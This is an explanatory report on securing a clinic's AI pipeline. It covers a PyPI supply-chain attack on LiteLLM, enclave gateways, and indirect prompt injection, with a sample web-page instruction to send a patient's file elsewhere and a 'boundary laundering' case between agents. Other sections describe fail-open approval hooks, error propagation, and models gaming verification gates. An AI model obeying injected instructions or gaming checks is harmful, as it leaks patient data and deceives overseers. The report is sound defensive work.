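The clinic can avoid a hostile gateway operator by running the gateway software on its own computer, but the software itself can be malicious. LiteLLM is a popular open-source gateway that Python programmers usually install from PyPI, the main public index of Python packages. On 24 March 2026, an attacker published two malicious versions of it on PyPI. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) identifies them as 1.82.7, where the attacker altered the gateway's server code, and 1.82.8, which also contained a new file. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) explains that the new file ran whenever any Python program started, even one that didn't use LiteLLM.

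The malicious code collected passwords, access keys for cloud services and databases, and other secrets, then sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. The company FutureSearch discovered the attack because a mistake in the malicious code crashed one of its computers. A code editor plug-in had installed the new version of LiteLLM automatically.

Accounts differ on how long the packages were available. LiteLLM states that PyPI blocked them after about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives two hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, and more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's figure is more credible, because PyPI runs the index and dates the first user report to 79 minutes after the upload. The number of victims is probably well below 119,000, since automated systems often download the same package repeatedly.

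LiteLLM and PyPI both trace the attack to Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM used when building new releases. Attackers had already compromised Trivy, and this exposed a credential for publishing LiteLLM packages. The attack did not affect people who used LiteLLM's official Docker image (a ready-made installation with fixed versions of its components), installed the program from its source code, or kept an earlier version.

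The published accounts describe stolen secrets but do not mention altered replies. A stolen API key could still harm the clinic, because the thief could run up charges and might be able to open files the clinic had stored with the provider.

PyPI recommends two habits that would have prevented most infections. A lock file fixes the exact version and hash of every package, so an installation can't pick up a new release unnoticed. A cooldown makes the installer ignore releases newer than a set age. The malicious versions were gone within a day, so a three-day cooldown would have avoided them. But a cooldown also delays urgent security fixes. According to the blog post, LiteLLM fixed a flaw in August 2026 that had let any user with an account on a gateway capture its provider keys. The clinic should therefore install security fixes immediately and let other updates wait. It should also run the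 gateway under a separate account that can't open patient files.

### Sealing the gateway with AEGIS

Attestation can make a rented gateway safer by letting the clinic check its software before sending any text. Xie and colleagues built a system called AEGIS that does this while moving as little of the gateway as possible into an enclave. The enclave does three things. It decrypts the customer's traffic, relays requests and replies unchanged, and holds the list of permitted provider addresses. The operator's ordinary server still logs customers in, chooses a provider account, stores the provider keys and does the billing. A request passes through the system as follows:

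1. The customer, or someone the customer trusts, reads the enclave's source code in advance, compiles it and records its measurement.
2. At the start of a session, a small program on the customer's computer compares the live enclave with that measurement. It sends neither the text nor the gateway password until the check succeeds.
3. The enclave decrypts the request and opens its own TLS connection to the provider. The operator can choose a provider by name but can't supply an address, so it can't redirect the text to a machine of its own.
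4. The enclave returns the provider's reply unchanged and tells the operator only the number of tokens, the status and the time taken.

Checking the gateway before sending text is important because a check that fails afterwards can't protect a diagnosis in that text. Some earlier gateways with attestation let the customer check only after the text had arrived.

The relay has 851 lines of code, few enough for one person to read. On a broader count that Xie and colleagues applied to both systems, AEGIS has 1,236 lines and the nearest open-source alternative has 10,434. They also planted ten faults in the code and asked two coding agents to find them. Codex found eight and Claude Code found all ten. The test was small and the developers planted the faults themselves, so it doesn't prove that an agent would catch a cleverly hidden one.

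AEGIS blocked all four types of attack from the gateway study, each of which succeeded against an ordinary gateway. It added a median of 5.7 milliseconds to a small request. The same relay without an enclave added 3.7, so the enclave accounted for about two milliseconds of the delay. A four-megabyte request, such as one with large images, took an extra 183 milliseconds. Since model calls in the tests took about a second, the clinic would hardly notice the delay for ordinary text.

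AEGIS assumes that the provider is honest. If the provider keeps the diagnosis, substitutes a cheaper model or returns a harmful tool call, AEGIS will still deliver the result. It also shares the hardware weaknesses of other enclaves. The operator can refuse service and, like an eavesdropper, can see the size and timing of each message. Xie and colleagues warn that the operator is better placed than an eavesdropper to reconstruct a streamed reply from that information, because it can use its own provider accounts to generate training examples. This is another reason for the clinic to switch streaming off.

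### Direct connections and signed replies

The simplest alternative is to call each provider directly. No gateway can then read or change requests or replies, although the provider's contractors may still handle the text. The clinic has to manage several accounts and message formats, and it loses automatic switching between providers.

The gateway study recommends signed replies instead. The provider would sign the name of the model, the content of any tool call and a random number from the customer. The coordinator would check the signature before acting, so it would notice if a gateway had altered the reply or returned an old one. According to the blog post, the researchers knew of no major provider that offered this for tool calls.

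In *VeriRouter* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a provider's signed certificate covering both the request and the reply took an average of 3.84 milliseconds, so speed is not a serious obstacle. But a signature can't show that a gateway followed its own rules when it chose the model or added hidden instructions to the request. *VeriRouter* therefore adds zero-knowledge proofs, which demonstrate that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. A gateway can use them to prove that it obeyed auditor-approved rules while keeping those rules secret from customers. The proofs added about four seconds per reply when the gateway chose a model for every message, and about a tenth of a second when it kept one model for a whole conversation.

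| | Direct connection | Gateway with signed replies | AEGIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a gateway read the request? | No gateway | Yes | No, only its size and timing |
| Can a gateway alter the reply unnoticed? | No gateway | No | No |
| Does the provider have to cooperate? | No | Yes | No |
| Does it work against a dishonest provider? | No | No | No |

Signed replies leave the biggest privacy gap because the gateway can still read every request. AEGIS is the better choice for a customer who needs a rented gateway, but it is a research prototype. The clinic has only three providers, so it can connect to them directly and keep its requests to different companies separate. A short program on the clinic's computer can translate between the message formats.

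### When a genuine reply contains an instruction

Suppose the coordinator downloads the insurer's policy from a website and asks an outside model to find the relevant rule. Someone has added an instruction to the page for AI systems to send the patient's file to a certain address. The outside model might repeat this instruction in its answer, and the coordinator might follow it. This is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a language model will read while doing a task for someone else. In direct prompt injection, the user types the harmful instruction.

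A secure connection doesn't protect against an injected instruction in a reply. The provider's model wrote the reply, so the provider would sign it and AEGIS would deliver it unchanged. The hospital letter and the translator's corrections could also carry an injected instruction without passing through any provider.

Language models are vulnerable to prompt injection because they receive instructions and data as the same kind of text. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) reviews several ways to help a model tell them apart. Developers can train the model to give some sources less authority, or they can filter out suspicious sentences, mark untrusted text or repeat the user's task after it. These methods depend on how the model has learned to behave and give no firm guarantee. The clinic may use them, but it should also assume that an injection will sometimes succeed and limit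 what it can do.

### Typed answers

The programs in the AppWorld study asked their local model for typed answers, such as a number, so that code could use them. The same restriction can stop many injections if an ordinary program rejects any answer that doesn't fit the required form.

For example, if the insurer's policy has 64 numbered rules, the coordinator can ask for a single number from 1 to 64. That answer contains only six bits, too little to spell out an instruction. An attacker could still make the model choose the wrong rule, which would weaken the appeal, but could not use the number to get the coordinator to send a file.

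Small additions to the answer, such as a free-text "explanation" field, can undo this protection because they can carry an injected instruction. The text of the chosen rule also comes from an untrusted page, so a simple program should copy it into the draft without showing it to a model that can take actions.

When the coordinator asks an outside model to draft an appeal letter, it has to accept free text, so it can't restrict the reply to a fixed data type such as a number. It can save the draft as a document for a member of staff to read, but it should not choose its next action while the draft is in its context.

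### Least privilege

An injected instruction can only use the permissions of the program that follows it. Security engineers therefore apply the principle of least privilege, under which each part of a system gets only the access it needs for its own work. For the clinic, this could mean the following division:

| Part of the system | What it can read | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| File reader | The patient's file | Return extracts to the coordinator |
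| Sender | Messages that have passed the privacy checks | Contact the approved providers |
| Reply reader | Replies and downloaded pages | Return a typed answer or save a draft |
| Letter program | The draft and the extracted facts | Save the finished letter |
| Member of staff | All of these | Send the letter to the insurer |

The reply reader is the part most exposed to injected text, so it has no access to the patient's file, API keys or the internet. If a web page contains an instruction to send the file somewhere, the reader has neither the file nor a way to send it. As with private subtasks, the clinic should have the operating system enforce these limits rather than rely on written instructions to the model.

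This arrangement makes the system somewhat less flexible. A single agent with every permission could notice that an important document was missing and email the hospital to request it, but the divided system would have to stop and ask a member of staff.

### Approval before actions

The clinic should require a person's approval before the coordinator sends a letter, installs software, makes a payment or deletes a record, since these actions are hard to reverse. This applies even if a program has permission to prepare them. Reading the clinic's own copy of a policy doesn't need approval.

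Approval only works if people keep it switched on. Fu and colleagues write that most users of coding agents approve actions automatically because constant questions slow them down. Automatic approval was also on in about nine out of ten Codex sessions recorded by the decoy gateways. If the clinic's coordinator asked for permission 60 times per appeal, staff would soon stop reading the requests. They would be more likely to read two requests carefully, one to send the facts to an outside model and one to send the finished letter.

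The person also needs to see the action itself. In the subtler attacks by Fu and colleagues, the explanation matched the malicious action and made it look reasonable. An ordinary program should therefore display the real recipient, the full text and every attachment, without a summary from the model that proposed the action.

A program that enforces approval has to fail closed. The blog post shows how easy this is to get wrong in Claude Code, which lets users add their own check before each tool call. If that check crashes or takes too long, the tool call goes through the normal permission process, and in a session with automatic approval it runs. A spelling mistake in the settings can also leave the check switched off without warning. The clinic should include the approval step when it tests whether its system fails closed.

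### Fixing the plan before reading untrusted text

CaMeL, a 2025 design, allows an agent to use untrusted text without letting that text add steps to its plan. It develops an idea by the programmer Simon Willison, who proposed separating a model that can take actions from one that reads untrusted material. If the clinic used CaMeL to find a policy rule and add it to a draft, the process would have four steps:

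1. A planning model reads only the staff member's request. It writes a short program that opens the policy, finds the rule and adds it to the draft.
2. The program gives the policy to a second model, which reads it but has no tools.
3. The program stores the second model's answer without showing it to the planning model.
4. Before each tool call, the software that runs the program checks where the data came from and whether a security rule allows the action. One such rule could be that nothing from a patient's file may go to an address outside the clinic.

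If the policy contains an instruction to email the file, the second model might repeat it, but the program has no step that sends an email. Untrusted text can still influence a choice already in the plan, such as which of two forms to use. It can also corrupt the content of a permitted step, for example by adding a false sentence to the draft. The security rules in step 4 can stop some harmful uses of such content, but they can't detect whether a sentence is true.

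*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL as blocking nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a standard test of prompt injection, while letting agents complete about as many tasks as they do without it. But AgentDojo tests one agent at a time, and a coordinator works with several. Peters-Gill and colleagues examined what happens when one protected agent passes text to another.

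Researchers had three agents summarise information about job applicants and send the summary to a colleague. One agent coordinated the work, one read a database and one sent messages. Each used CaMeL, with GPT-5.2 as both the planning and the reading model, but without additional security rules. The researchers hid an instruction in the database. The coordinating and database agents followed their original plans, but the coordinating agent then included the summary in its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent's planning model treated the whole request as trusted and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

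Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because untrusted text becomes trusted when it crosses from one agent to the next. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately. The receiving agent's planning model sees the instruction "send this summary to Julie" but not the summary. They compared the designs on a version of AgentDojo that they had extended to several agents:

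| Protection | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 12.9% |
| CaMeL in each agent | 0.2% |
| Multi-CaMeL | 0.0% |

Most of the improvement came from protecting each agent individually. If attempts were independent, an attacker with ten tries would succeed at least once about 75% of the time without protection and 2% of the time with CaMeL in each agent. But an attacker who knew about the weakness between agents would target it, as the researchers did, and could succeed more often than the average of 0.2% per attempt. In a test of another known attack, CaMeL in each agent stopped all five attempts, but five is too few to rule out a success rate as high as 45%.

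Multi-CaMeL also completed fewer tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that the loss tended to shrink as models became more capable and was modest for the strongest ones. The clinic's planning model runs on an office computer, so its loss would probably be larger. In the AppWorld study, the best planner scored about 20 points lower when it had to write the program before seeing the data. That design differs from CaMeL in other ways, so the drop is only a rough guide to the loss from a fixed plan. Still, it suggests that a fixed plan suits routine jobs, such as finding a rule and filling in a letter, better than jobs where each discovery determines the next step.

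The clinic also can't reproduce multi-CaMeL's separate data channel with a careful prompt. When the coordinator sends one model's answer to another through an ordinary API, the second model reads the instruction and the answer together, so the coordinator should trust the second reply no more than the document the first model read. Staff can create the same problem by pasting an email into a request, because the planning model treats everything in the request as the user's words. A separate field for pasted material, which only the model without tools can read, would avoid this.

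## How an error passes from one step to the next

A reply can arrive unaltered, contain no hidden instruction and still be wrong. By assumption, each of the four steps in the clinic's appeal is correct 95% of the time if it receives correct material. If the steps succeed or fail independently, the chance that all four are correct is:

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.815

If an appeal goes through four steps, each correct 95% of the time, and errors occur independently, about 18.5% of appeals would contain at least one error. With ten such steps, only about 60% would be free of errors. For 95% of four-step appeals to be free of errors, each step would have to be correct about 98.7% of the time.

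### Where the formula misleads

The formula treats every error as a failure of the whole job, which is too pessimistic. An extraction error in the date of a routine blood test is harmless if the letter never mentions the test. A later step may also repair an error, as when the translator notices the wrong drug in the clinic's rough translation. If half the errors at each step were harmless or repaired, about 90% of appeals would succeed.

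Several steps can also fail on the same appeal. A badly scanned file, for example, could cause errors in both the extraction and the translation. If each of the four steps fails on 5% of appeals, the share of appeals with no errors can range from 80%, when no appeal has more than one error, to 95%, when all four steps fail on the same appeals. If the errors are independent, the share is about 81%, near the bottom of that range.

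Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, point out that an agent may reject, revise or adopt a wrong statement, and that different mixtures of these responses can produce the same final answer. They therefore run each task twice, once with a planted error, and measure how much each agent's input and output differ between the two runs. For a single kind of error, their model simplifies to:

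change in output = *m* × change in input

Each agent multiplies the size of an error by a factor *m*, so the error shrinks if *m* is below 1 and grows if *m* is above 1. Along a chain, the factors multiply. With assumed factors of 0.9 for extraction and 0.5 for drafting, an error of size 0.4 in the hospital letter would have a size of 0.18 in the appeal. The full method uses a matrix for each agent instead of a single factor, because one kind of error can lead to another.

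Yu and colleagues tested the method with three Qwen models and six arrangements of agents. Its predictions of which conditions were most vulnerable had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured results, where 1 is a perfect ranking, compared with 0.47 for a simpler regression. When they used the method to choose which agent should receive extra documents, accuracy rose by an average of 19 points and the agents used 16% more tokens. The comparison was with no extra documents, so giving them to any agent might have produced some of the gain.

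### How a wrong fact becomes harder to find

Suppose that the foreign hospital's letter states that Maria Keller took methotrexate "for about 5 months, by her own account", and that the extraction step misreads this as 15 months. The error could then change in this way:

1. **Extraction:** "Methotrexate for 15 months." Anyone with the hospital letter can find the mistake.
2. **Policy rule:** "The patient meets the 12-month requirement." To check this, a reader has to know which number it came from.
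3. **Draft:** "A long and adequate course of methotrexate failed." The number is gone.
4. **Final reading:** The letter is consistent and well written, so the reader approves it.

The draft also no longer shows that the figure came from the hospital letter. The first step removed the words "about" and "by her own account", which might have prompted someone to check.

The clinic's privacy measures make this worse. An outside model that drafts the letter from a rewritten request has no access to the file, so it can't detect that the number of months is wrong. When the clinic discloses less, it has to do more of the checking on its own computer.

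Sending more context with each handoff is only a partial remedy. In the chain that *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) models, every agent receives the original prompt and all earlier outputs. Later agents can use these to improve the work, but they also receive every earlier mistake. An error may also pass through several steps before anyone sees its effects. In one set of failed runs that *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) analyses, the median number of steps before a visible failure was five after an invented fact and 8.5 after a misread observation.

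### Measuring the loss

*The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) measured how error detection changes along a chain of four GPT-4o-mini agents that wrote financial reports. The researcher agent extracted figures from company filings, and the analyst calculated changes and ratios from the researcher's output alone. The writer turned these into a few hundred words of prose, which the reviewer checked for consistency without seeing the filings.

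Right after the first stage, a program inserted 346 errors into the answers to 140 questions. It changed amounts by 15% to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 points. In one example, a cost of $63.1 billion became $71.2 billion. The analyst calculated an 8.3% increase from the false figure, the writer attributed the increase to supply problems, and the reviewer approved the result.

Singh and Pawar then tried to find the errors at every stage in two ways. GPT-4o looked for suspicious claims without access to the sources, and a simple program compared the numbers with reference values. These are the percentages of planted errors that each method detected:

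| Output checked | GPT-4o | Number matching | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher's figures | 72.0 | 91.9 | 97.7 |
| Analyst's calculations | 60.4 | 73.1 | 84.4 |
| Writer's prose | 53.2 | 65.0 | 76.3 |
| Reviewed report | 50.9 | 67.1 | 76.3 |

The largest fall came at the first handoff, when raw figures became calculations. The reviewer made little difference. Singh and Pawar report that 97.7% of errors were detectable at the first stage, although they also write that all of them were. Both methods missed the remaining errors, about eight, at that stage, but at least one method found each of them later.

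At the end, 23.7% of the errors were detected by neither method. Some of these may have dropped out of the report and done no harm. In a later experiment with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 39% of the planted errors were absent from the final text even though nobody had checked for them.

The pair describe the process as a Markov model, in which the chance of the next change depends only on the error's present state. The four states are raw fact, derived figure, narrative and invisible. If *s*_k is the probability that an error escapes the check at handoff *k*, the probability that it survives all three is:

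P(survival) = *s*_1 × *s*_2 × *s*_3

### Early checks and late checks

The experiment with Gemini compared the same chain with no checks, with a check after the last agent, and with a check after each of the first three agents. Every check used the same program, which compared numbers with reference values and allowed a difference of 2%.

| | No checks | Check at the end | Checks at each handoff |
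|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors left in the final report | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports with no planted error | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Quality score (1 to 5) | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

The early checks were far more effective, but the comparison favoured them because they could pass a correction to the next agent, while the final check could only report a problem. A final check that sent the work back for repair would probably have done better than 58.4%. All the checks also had the correct numbers to compare against, which a real chain would have only if it kept the source.

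The first check caught 75.4% of the planted errors, and all three together caught 76.9%. This is good evidence for checking the extracted facts before using them.

The evidence that later checks are nearly useless is weaker. The second check caught 51.7% of the errors and the third 10.7%, so Singh and Pawar put the chances of an error escaping the first, second and third checks at 24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3%. But these catch rates are percentages of all 346 errors, including those that were already gone. By the paper's count, only about a quarter of the errors remained in the writer's prose, so the third check apparently caught a little over 40% of the errors it could have caught. The paper's model also predicts a survival rate of 10.6%, well below the measured 16.2%.

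The lower quality score is partly misleading because the evaluator judged consistency without knowing the correct figures, so a fluent report with a false number could score higher than one with a missing number. But numbers did go missing. In 87 of 266 interventions, the check removed a wrong number and the next agent failed to insert the right one. The clinic's program should therefore write the correct value into the record itself instead of asking a model to do it.

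A structured handoff passes on each fact in fixed fields, together with its source. Singh and Pawar did not test this method. The clinic's fields could be the value, the quoted passage, the page number and any doubt expressed in the source. The next step would then receive the misread fact as "15 months" beside the quotation "about 5 months, by her own account", and a program could flag the mismatch.

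### What a verification gate gains

A verification gate is a check that a result must pass before the next step may use it. Suppose that the clinic's gate accepts 95% of correct results and 20% of wrong ones. Both rates are assumed. Of 1,000 results from a step that is right 95% of the time:

- 950 are correct, and the gate accepts about 902 of them.
- 50 are wrong, and the gate accepts 10 of them.

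About 912 results pass, of which 98.9% are correct. The same calculation is simpler in odds, meaning the number of correct results for each wrong one:

odds after the gate = odds before × (share of correct results accepted ÷ share of wrong results accepted)

Here the odds before the gate are 0.95 ÷ 0.05, or 19. The gate multiplies them by 0.95 ÷ 0.20, or 4.75, which gives about 90. *Maestro Order* (Aksu, 2026) builds a system around this rule. Its controller requests new attempts until one passes every gate or the budget runs out, and it counts a crashed check as a rejection.

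If the clinic redoes each rejected step until the gate accepts it, the four-step chain is correct 95.7% of the time (0.989⁴). The gate accepts 91.25% of attempts, so each step takes about 1.1 attempts on average. Redoing steps adds roughly 10% more work and reduces the share of appeals with an error from 18.5% to 4.3%.

This result depends most on the assumption that retries are independent, so that a second attempt is as likely to be right as the first. A model that misreads a faint scan will probably misread it again. In the extreme case, the model always fails on the same 5% of cases while the gate decides afresh each time. The gate will then eventually let every one of those wrong results through, and the retries gain nothing. A limit on attempts, after which a staff member does the step, avoids this:

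| Procedure | Step correct | All four steps correct |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 95.0% | 81.5% |
| Redo until accepted, retries independent | 98.9% | 95.7% |
| Redo until accepted, same cases always fail | 95.0% | 81.5% |
| Two attempts, then staff, same cases always fail | 98.2% | 93.0% |
| One attempt, then staff | 99.0% | 96.1% |

The last two rows assume that staff make no mistakes. Sending a step to staff after one rejection is the safest option and does not depend on retries being independent, but 31% of appeals would then need a person for at least one step. More than half of the rejected results would be correct, because correct results are much more common than wrong ones. With two attempts, about 13% of appeals would need a person.

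The calculation also assumes that the gate's error rates are known and apply to this kind of work. If the gate accepted half of the wrong results instead of a fifth, the four-step chain would be correct 89.6% of the time. The gate also has to detect errors from earlier steps. A gate that compares the draft with the extracted facts will accept "15 months" if that is what the extraction produced.

A second gate would multiply the odds of a correct result again only if it made different mistakes from the first. In Aksu's simulation, a step that was right 55% of the time reached 97.8% with two gates and 99.9% with four, using 7.4 and 17.3 calls respectively. The simulation assumed that the gates' mistakes were independent, so it confirms the arithmetic and the software but provides little evidence about real models. Aksu also warns that a gate loses its value when models learn to produce whatever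 it accepts. This could happen in a mild form at the clinic if a model received the gate's objections and changed the wording without correcting the facts.

### Do groups of agents multiply errors?

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known figures on error amplification. Its latest version covers 260 configurations, drawn from nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, six benchmarks and five agent arrangements. The benchmarks include financial analysis, web research, office tasks and programming. The researchers kept the tools and prompts the same and matched the computing budgets.

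- **Single agent:** one model does everything.
- **Independent:** three agents work separately, and the system joins their outputs without comparing them.
- **Centralised:** an orchestrator assigns work to three agents and reviews what they return.
- **Decentralised:** three agents debate and try to agree.
- **Hybrid:** an orchestrator directs the agents, which can also consult one another.

The study measures error amplification in two ways. The task-level measure divides the group's failure rate by the single agent's. The trace-level measure uses the tokens in each run's record to estimate how much extra work coordination failures cause.

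| Arrangement | Tasks completed | Failure rate relative to a single agent | Trace-level amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

The third column is calculated from the completion rates in the second. Kim and colleagues give about 1.1 to 1.3 for the task-level measure, which does not quite match their completion rates. Either way, independent agents failed somewhat more often than a single agent, and the other groups failed about as often as the single agent.

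The figure of 17.2 is therefore a trace-level measure, not a ratio of failure rates. A single agent failed on 53.4% of the tasks, so even a group that failed on every task would have a failure rate only about 1.9 times as high. The trace-level measure has no such upper limit. A group can spend many tokens repeating and correcting its own mistakes and still finish the task.

People who quote the study often rely on its first version. *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026), a post on Google's research blog, still gives the first version's count of 180 configurations. The amplification figures of 17.2 and 4.4 have not changed, but other results have. The formula for predicting performance explained 51% of the variation in held-out configurations in the first version and 37% in the latest. The first version also listed error amplification among three dominant effects,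 but in the latest regression it has no significant effect once the other measures are included. Such an effect would be hard to detect because the study assigns a single amplification value to each arrangement and uses it for every benchmark.

The effect of using several agents depended on the type of task. On financial analysis, where agents could study different sources in parallel, centralised groups completed 63.1% of tasks and single agents 34.9%. On a planning game where each move depended on the last, every kind of group did worse than a single agent, which completed 56.8% of tasks, while independent agents completed 17.0%. The clinic can safely divide the extraction among many short requests because they don't depend on one another, but it has less to gain from dividing the argument of a letter among several models.

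Review by an orchestrator also reduced some errors more than others. Omissions of needed context fell from 15.8–25.2% to 8.3%, but accumulated numerical errors fell only from 20.9–24.1% to 18.3%. A program can check for numerical errors more reliably than a model.

### The coordinator as a single point of failure

Every step of the appeal depends on the coordinator. If it asks three outside models about last year's policy, all three may answer correctly and the appeal will still cite the wrong rule. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* traces a fifth of the failed runs of one agent system, CaptainAgent, to this kind of error, in which a manager gave the group the wrong task.

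Kim and colleagues tested weak orchestrators on web research by pairing strong and weak models from the same company. These are the percentages of tasks completed:

| Company | Weak orchestrator, strong workers | Strong orchestrator, weak workers | All strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 21 | 19 | 34 |
| Google | 23 | 18 | 37 |
| Anthropic | 42 | 37 | 43 |

With OpenAI's and Google's models, a weak orchestrator lowered the score by 13 to 14 points even though the workers were strong. The Anthropic result is uncertain because another part of the paper gives 32% for the all-strong group, which would mean that the group with a weak orchestrator did better. Groups with weak workers scored slightly lower than groups with a weak orchestrator for all three companies' models, but the differences are small for a test of this size. The weak models were also commercial cloud models, so the results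 are only a rough guide to how a model on an office computer would perform.

A weak coordinator has difficulty judging replies from strong models because their errors are harder to see. *Variation in Verification* (2025) paired 15 models as checkers with 15 as authors. Weak authors often contradicted themselves or made other surface errors that a checker could recognise, while stronger authors made fewer such errors. *Hard2Verify* (2025) found the same pattern in difficult mathematics, where GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 all found errors more easily in the work of Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three. As a checker, Claude Sonnet 4 marked nearly everything as correct and could not identify the errors in the stronger models' work.

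Having the local model check the answer at every step would reduce the clinic's errors only slightly. Suppose that a strong outside model is right 98% of the time, and that the local model accepts 95% of its correct answers and 70% of its wrong ones. Accepted answers would then be right about 98.5% of the time, compared with 98% without the check.

Asking the outside model for more drafts doesn't solve the problem either, because one of five may be excellent but the coordinator still has to recognise it. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) calls this the generation-verification gap and reports that combining weak checkers is not enough to make them reliable. It proposes statistical methods for combining their verdicts using a small set of labelled examples. The clinic could label some invented appeals, but it would also need checkers that don't all make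 the same mistakes.

### Checks that do not need a stronger model

The coordinator can avoid much of the problem by leaving the judgement to a program. Aksu recommends checks that apply a fixed specification, such as running tests, recalculating a result or looking for support in a source, because a more persuasive wrong answer is no more likely to pass them. The clinic could use these:

| Result | What a program can check | What remains uncertain |
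|---|---|---|
| Treatment history | Each quotation appears in the file, and its numbers match the extracted values | Whether the passage supports the claim, and whether anything is missing |
| Length of treatment | The sum, recalculated from the dates | Whether the dates are right |
| Policy rule | The quoted text appears under the stated rule number in the current policy | Whether another rule overrides it |
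| Program from an outside model | It gives the right answers on invented files | How it handles cases that the tests left out |
| Translation | Numbers, dates and drug names match the original | Whether the meaning is right |
| Draft letter | Every number, date and drug appears in the extracted facts | Whether the argument is sound and persuasive |

The quotation check would catch the error about methotrexate, because the quotation contains a 5 and the extracted value is 15. The check should require the quotation to match the file exactly, apart from spacing and line breaks, since a model can produce a plausible quotation that appears nowhere in the file. But a genuine quotation can still mislead if, for example, a sentence about liver damage describes the patient's mother, or a doctor withdrew the diagnosis two pages later.

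Omissions are harder to catch because there is no quotation to check. The program can search the file for every drug on a standard list and flag those the extraction left out, but it can't search for a relevant event that nobody thought to list. It also can't determine whether liver damage justifies etanercept under this policy, or whether the letter leaves out the strongest argument.

The local model can help with these questions by pointing out possible flaws, but its approval should count for little. The coordinator could ask a second outside model and check whether the two agree, though this would mean another disclosure. The clinic already employs people who can read the whole file and judge the medical argument better than the local model can.

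## Combining answers from several models

When the local model can't judge an answer, the coordinator can ask several outside models the same question and compare their replies. A program can count votes when the answer is a rule number or a yes, but not when the models return three differently worded letters. Voting helps most when the models are about equally accurate and fail on different questions. Each additional provider receives a copy of the question, so the clinic loses the privacy it gains by dividing a patient's details among companies.

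Suppose the coordinator asks three outside models whether rule 12 of the insurer's policy covers etanercept for a patient harmed by methotrexate. Assume each model answers such questions correctly 90% of the time.

### What three votes are worth

If the models err independently, the majority is right whenever all three or exactly two of them are right:

0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.729 + 0.243 = 0.972

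This is a small case of the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists among the theorem's assumptions that voters are equally competent, are each right more often than wrong, choose between two options, and don't influence one another. When the assumptions hold, the majority's accuracy approaches 100% as the number of voters grows.

Language models are unlikely to err independently. In a simple alternative, all three models stand or fall together in a fraction *c* of cases, as if they were one model, and err independently in the rest. If each is right with probability *p*:

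P(majority right) = *c* × *p* + (1 − *c*) × (3*p*² − 2*p*³)

With *c* = 0.6, this gives 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.972, or 92.9%. In this mixture, *c* is also the correlation between any two models' errors. Shared failures also change what the clinic can learn from the votes:

| | Independent errors | Together in 60% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Majority is right | 97.2% | 92.9% |
| All three agree | 73.0% | 89.2% |
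| Majority is right when all three agree | 99.9% | 93.2% |
| Majority is right when they split 2–1 | 90.0% | 90.0% |

After a 2–1 split, the clinic knows no more than if it had asked one model, because the dissenting vote cancels one of the majority's votes. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) gives a larger example. The majority of 14 independent advisers, each right 70% of the time, is right 93.8% of the time. After an 8–6 split, the majority is right only 84.5% of the time, because a two-vote margin gives odds of (0.7 ÷ 0.3)², or about 5.4 to 1.

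Disagreement is also normal in a panel of reliable advisers. With 20 independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost certain to be right, but at least two advisers dissent in about 61% of cases. Agreement can mislead too, since the votes alone don't show whether a unanimous panel is right.

Correlation also limits the benefit of a larger panel. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a study of voting in competition mathematics, uses a standard formula for the effective number of votes, where *N* is the number of votes and ρ the average correlation between errors:

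N_eff = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1) × ρ)

At a correlation of ρ = 0.3, eight votes count as 2.6 independent votes. At the clinic's assumed correlation of 0.6, three votes count as 1.4, and adding more models could not raise the total above 1.7.

At the prices assumed earlier for the appeal letter ($20 for a correct result, a $0.50 fee and $2 for disclosing a rewritten request), two extra providers cost the clinic $5. Raising accuracy from 90% to 92.9% is worth only $0.58, and even with independent errors the gain would be worth only $1.44. If the question contained nothing about a patient, the disclosure price might be close to zero, leaving $1 in fees. Voting would then be worthwhile with independent errors but not with the assumed correlation.

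### How often models fail together

The broadest measurements are in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which collected the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from Helm, a Stanford leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the agreement was 42%, compared with 12.7% by chance.

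Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, by about two percentage points on Helm and seven on Hugging Face. More accurate models also agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies, so a group of only the best models tends to make similar mistakes. Different brand names don't guarantee different models either. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two.

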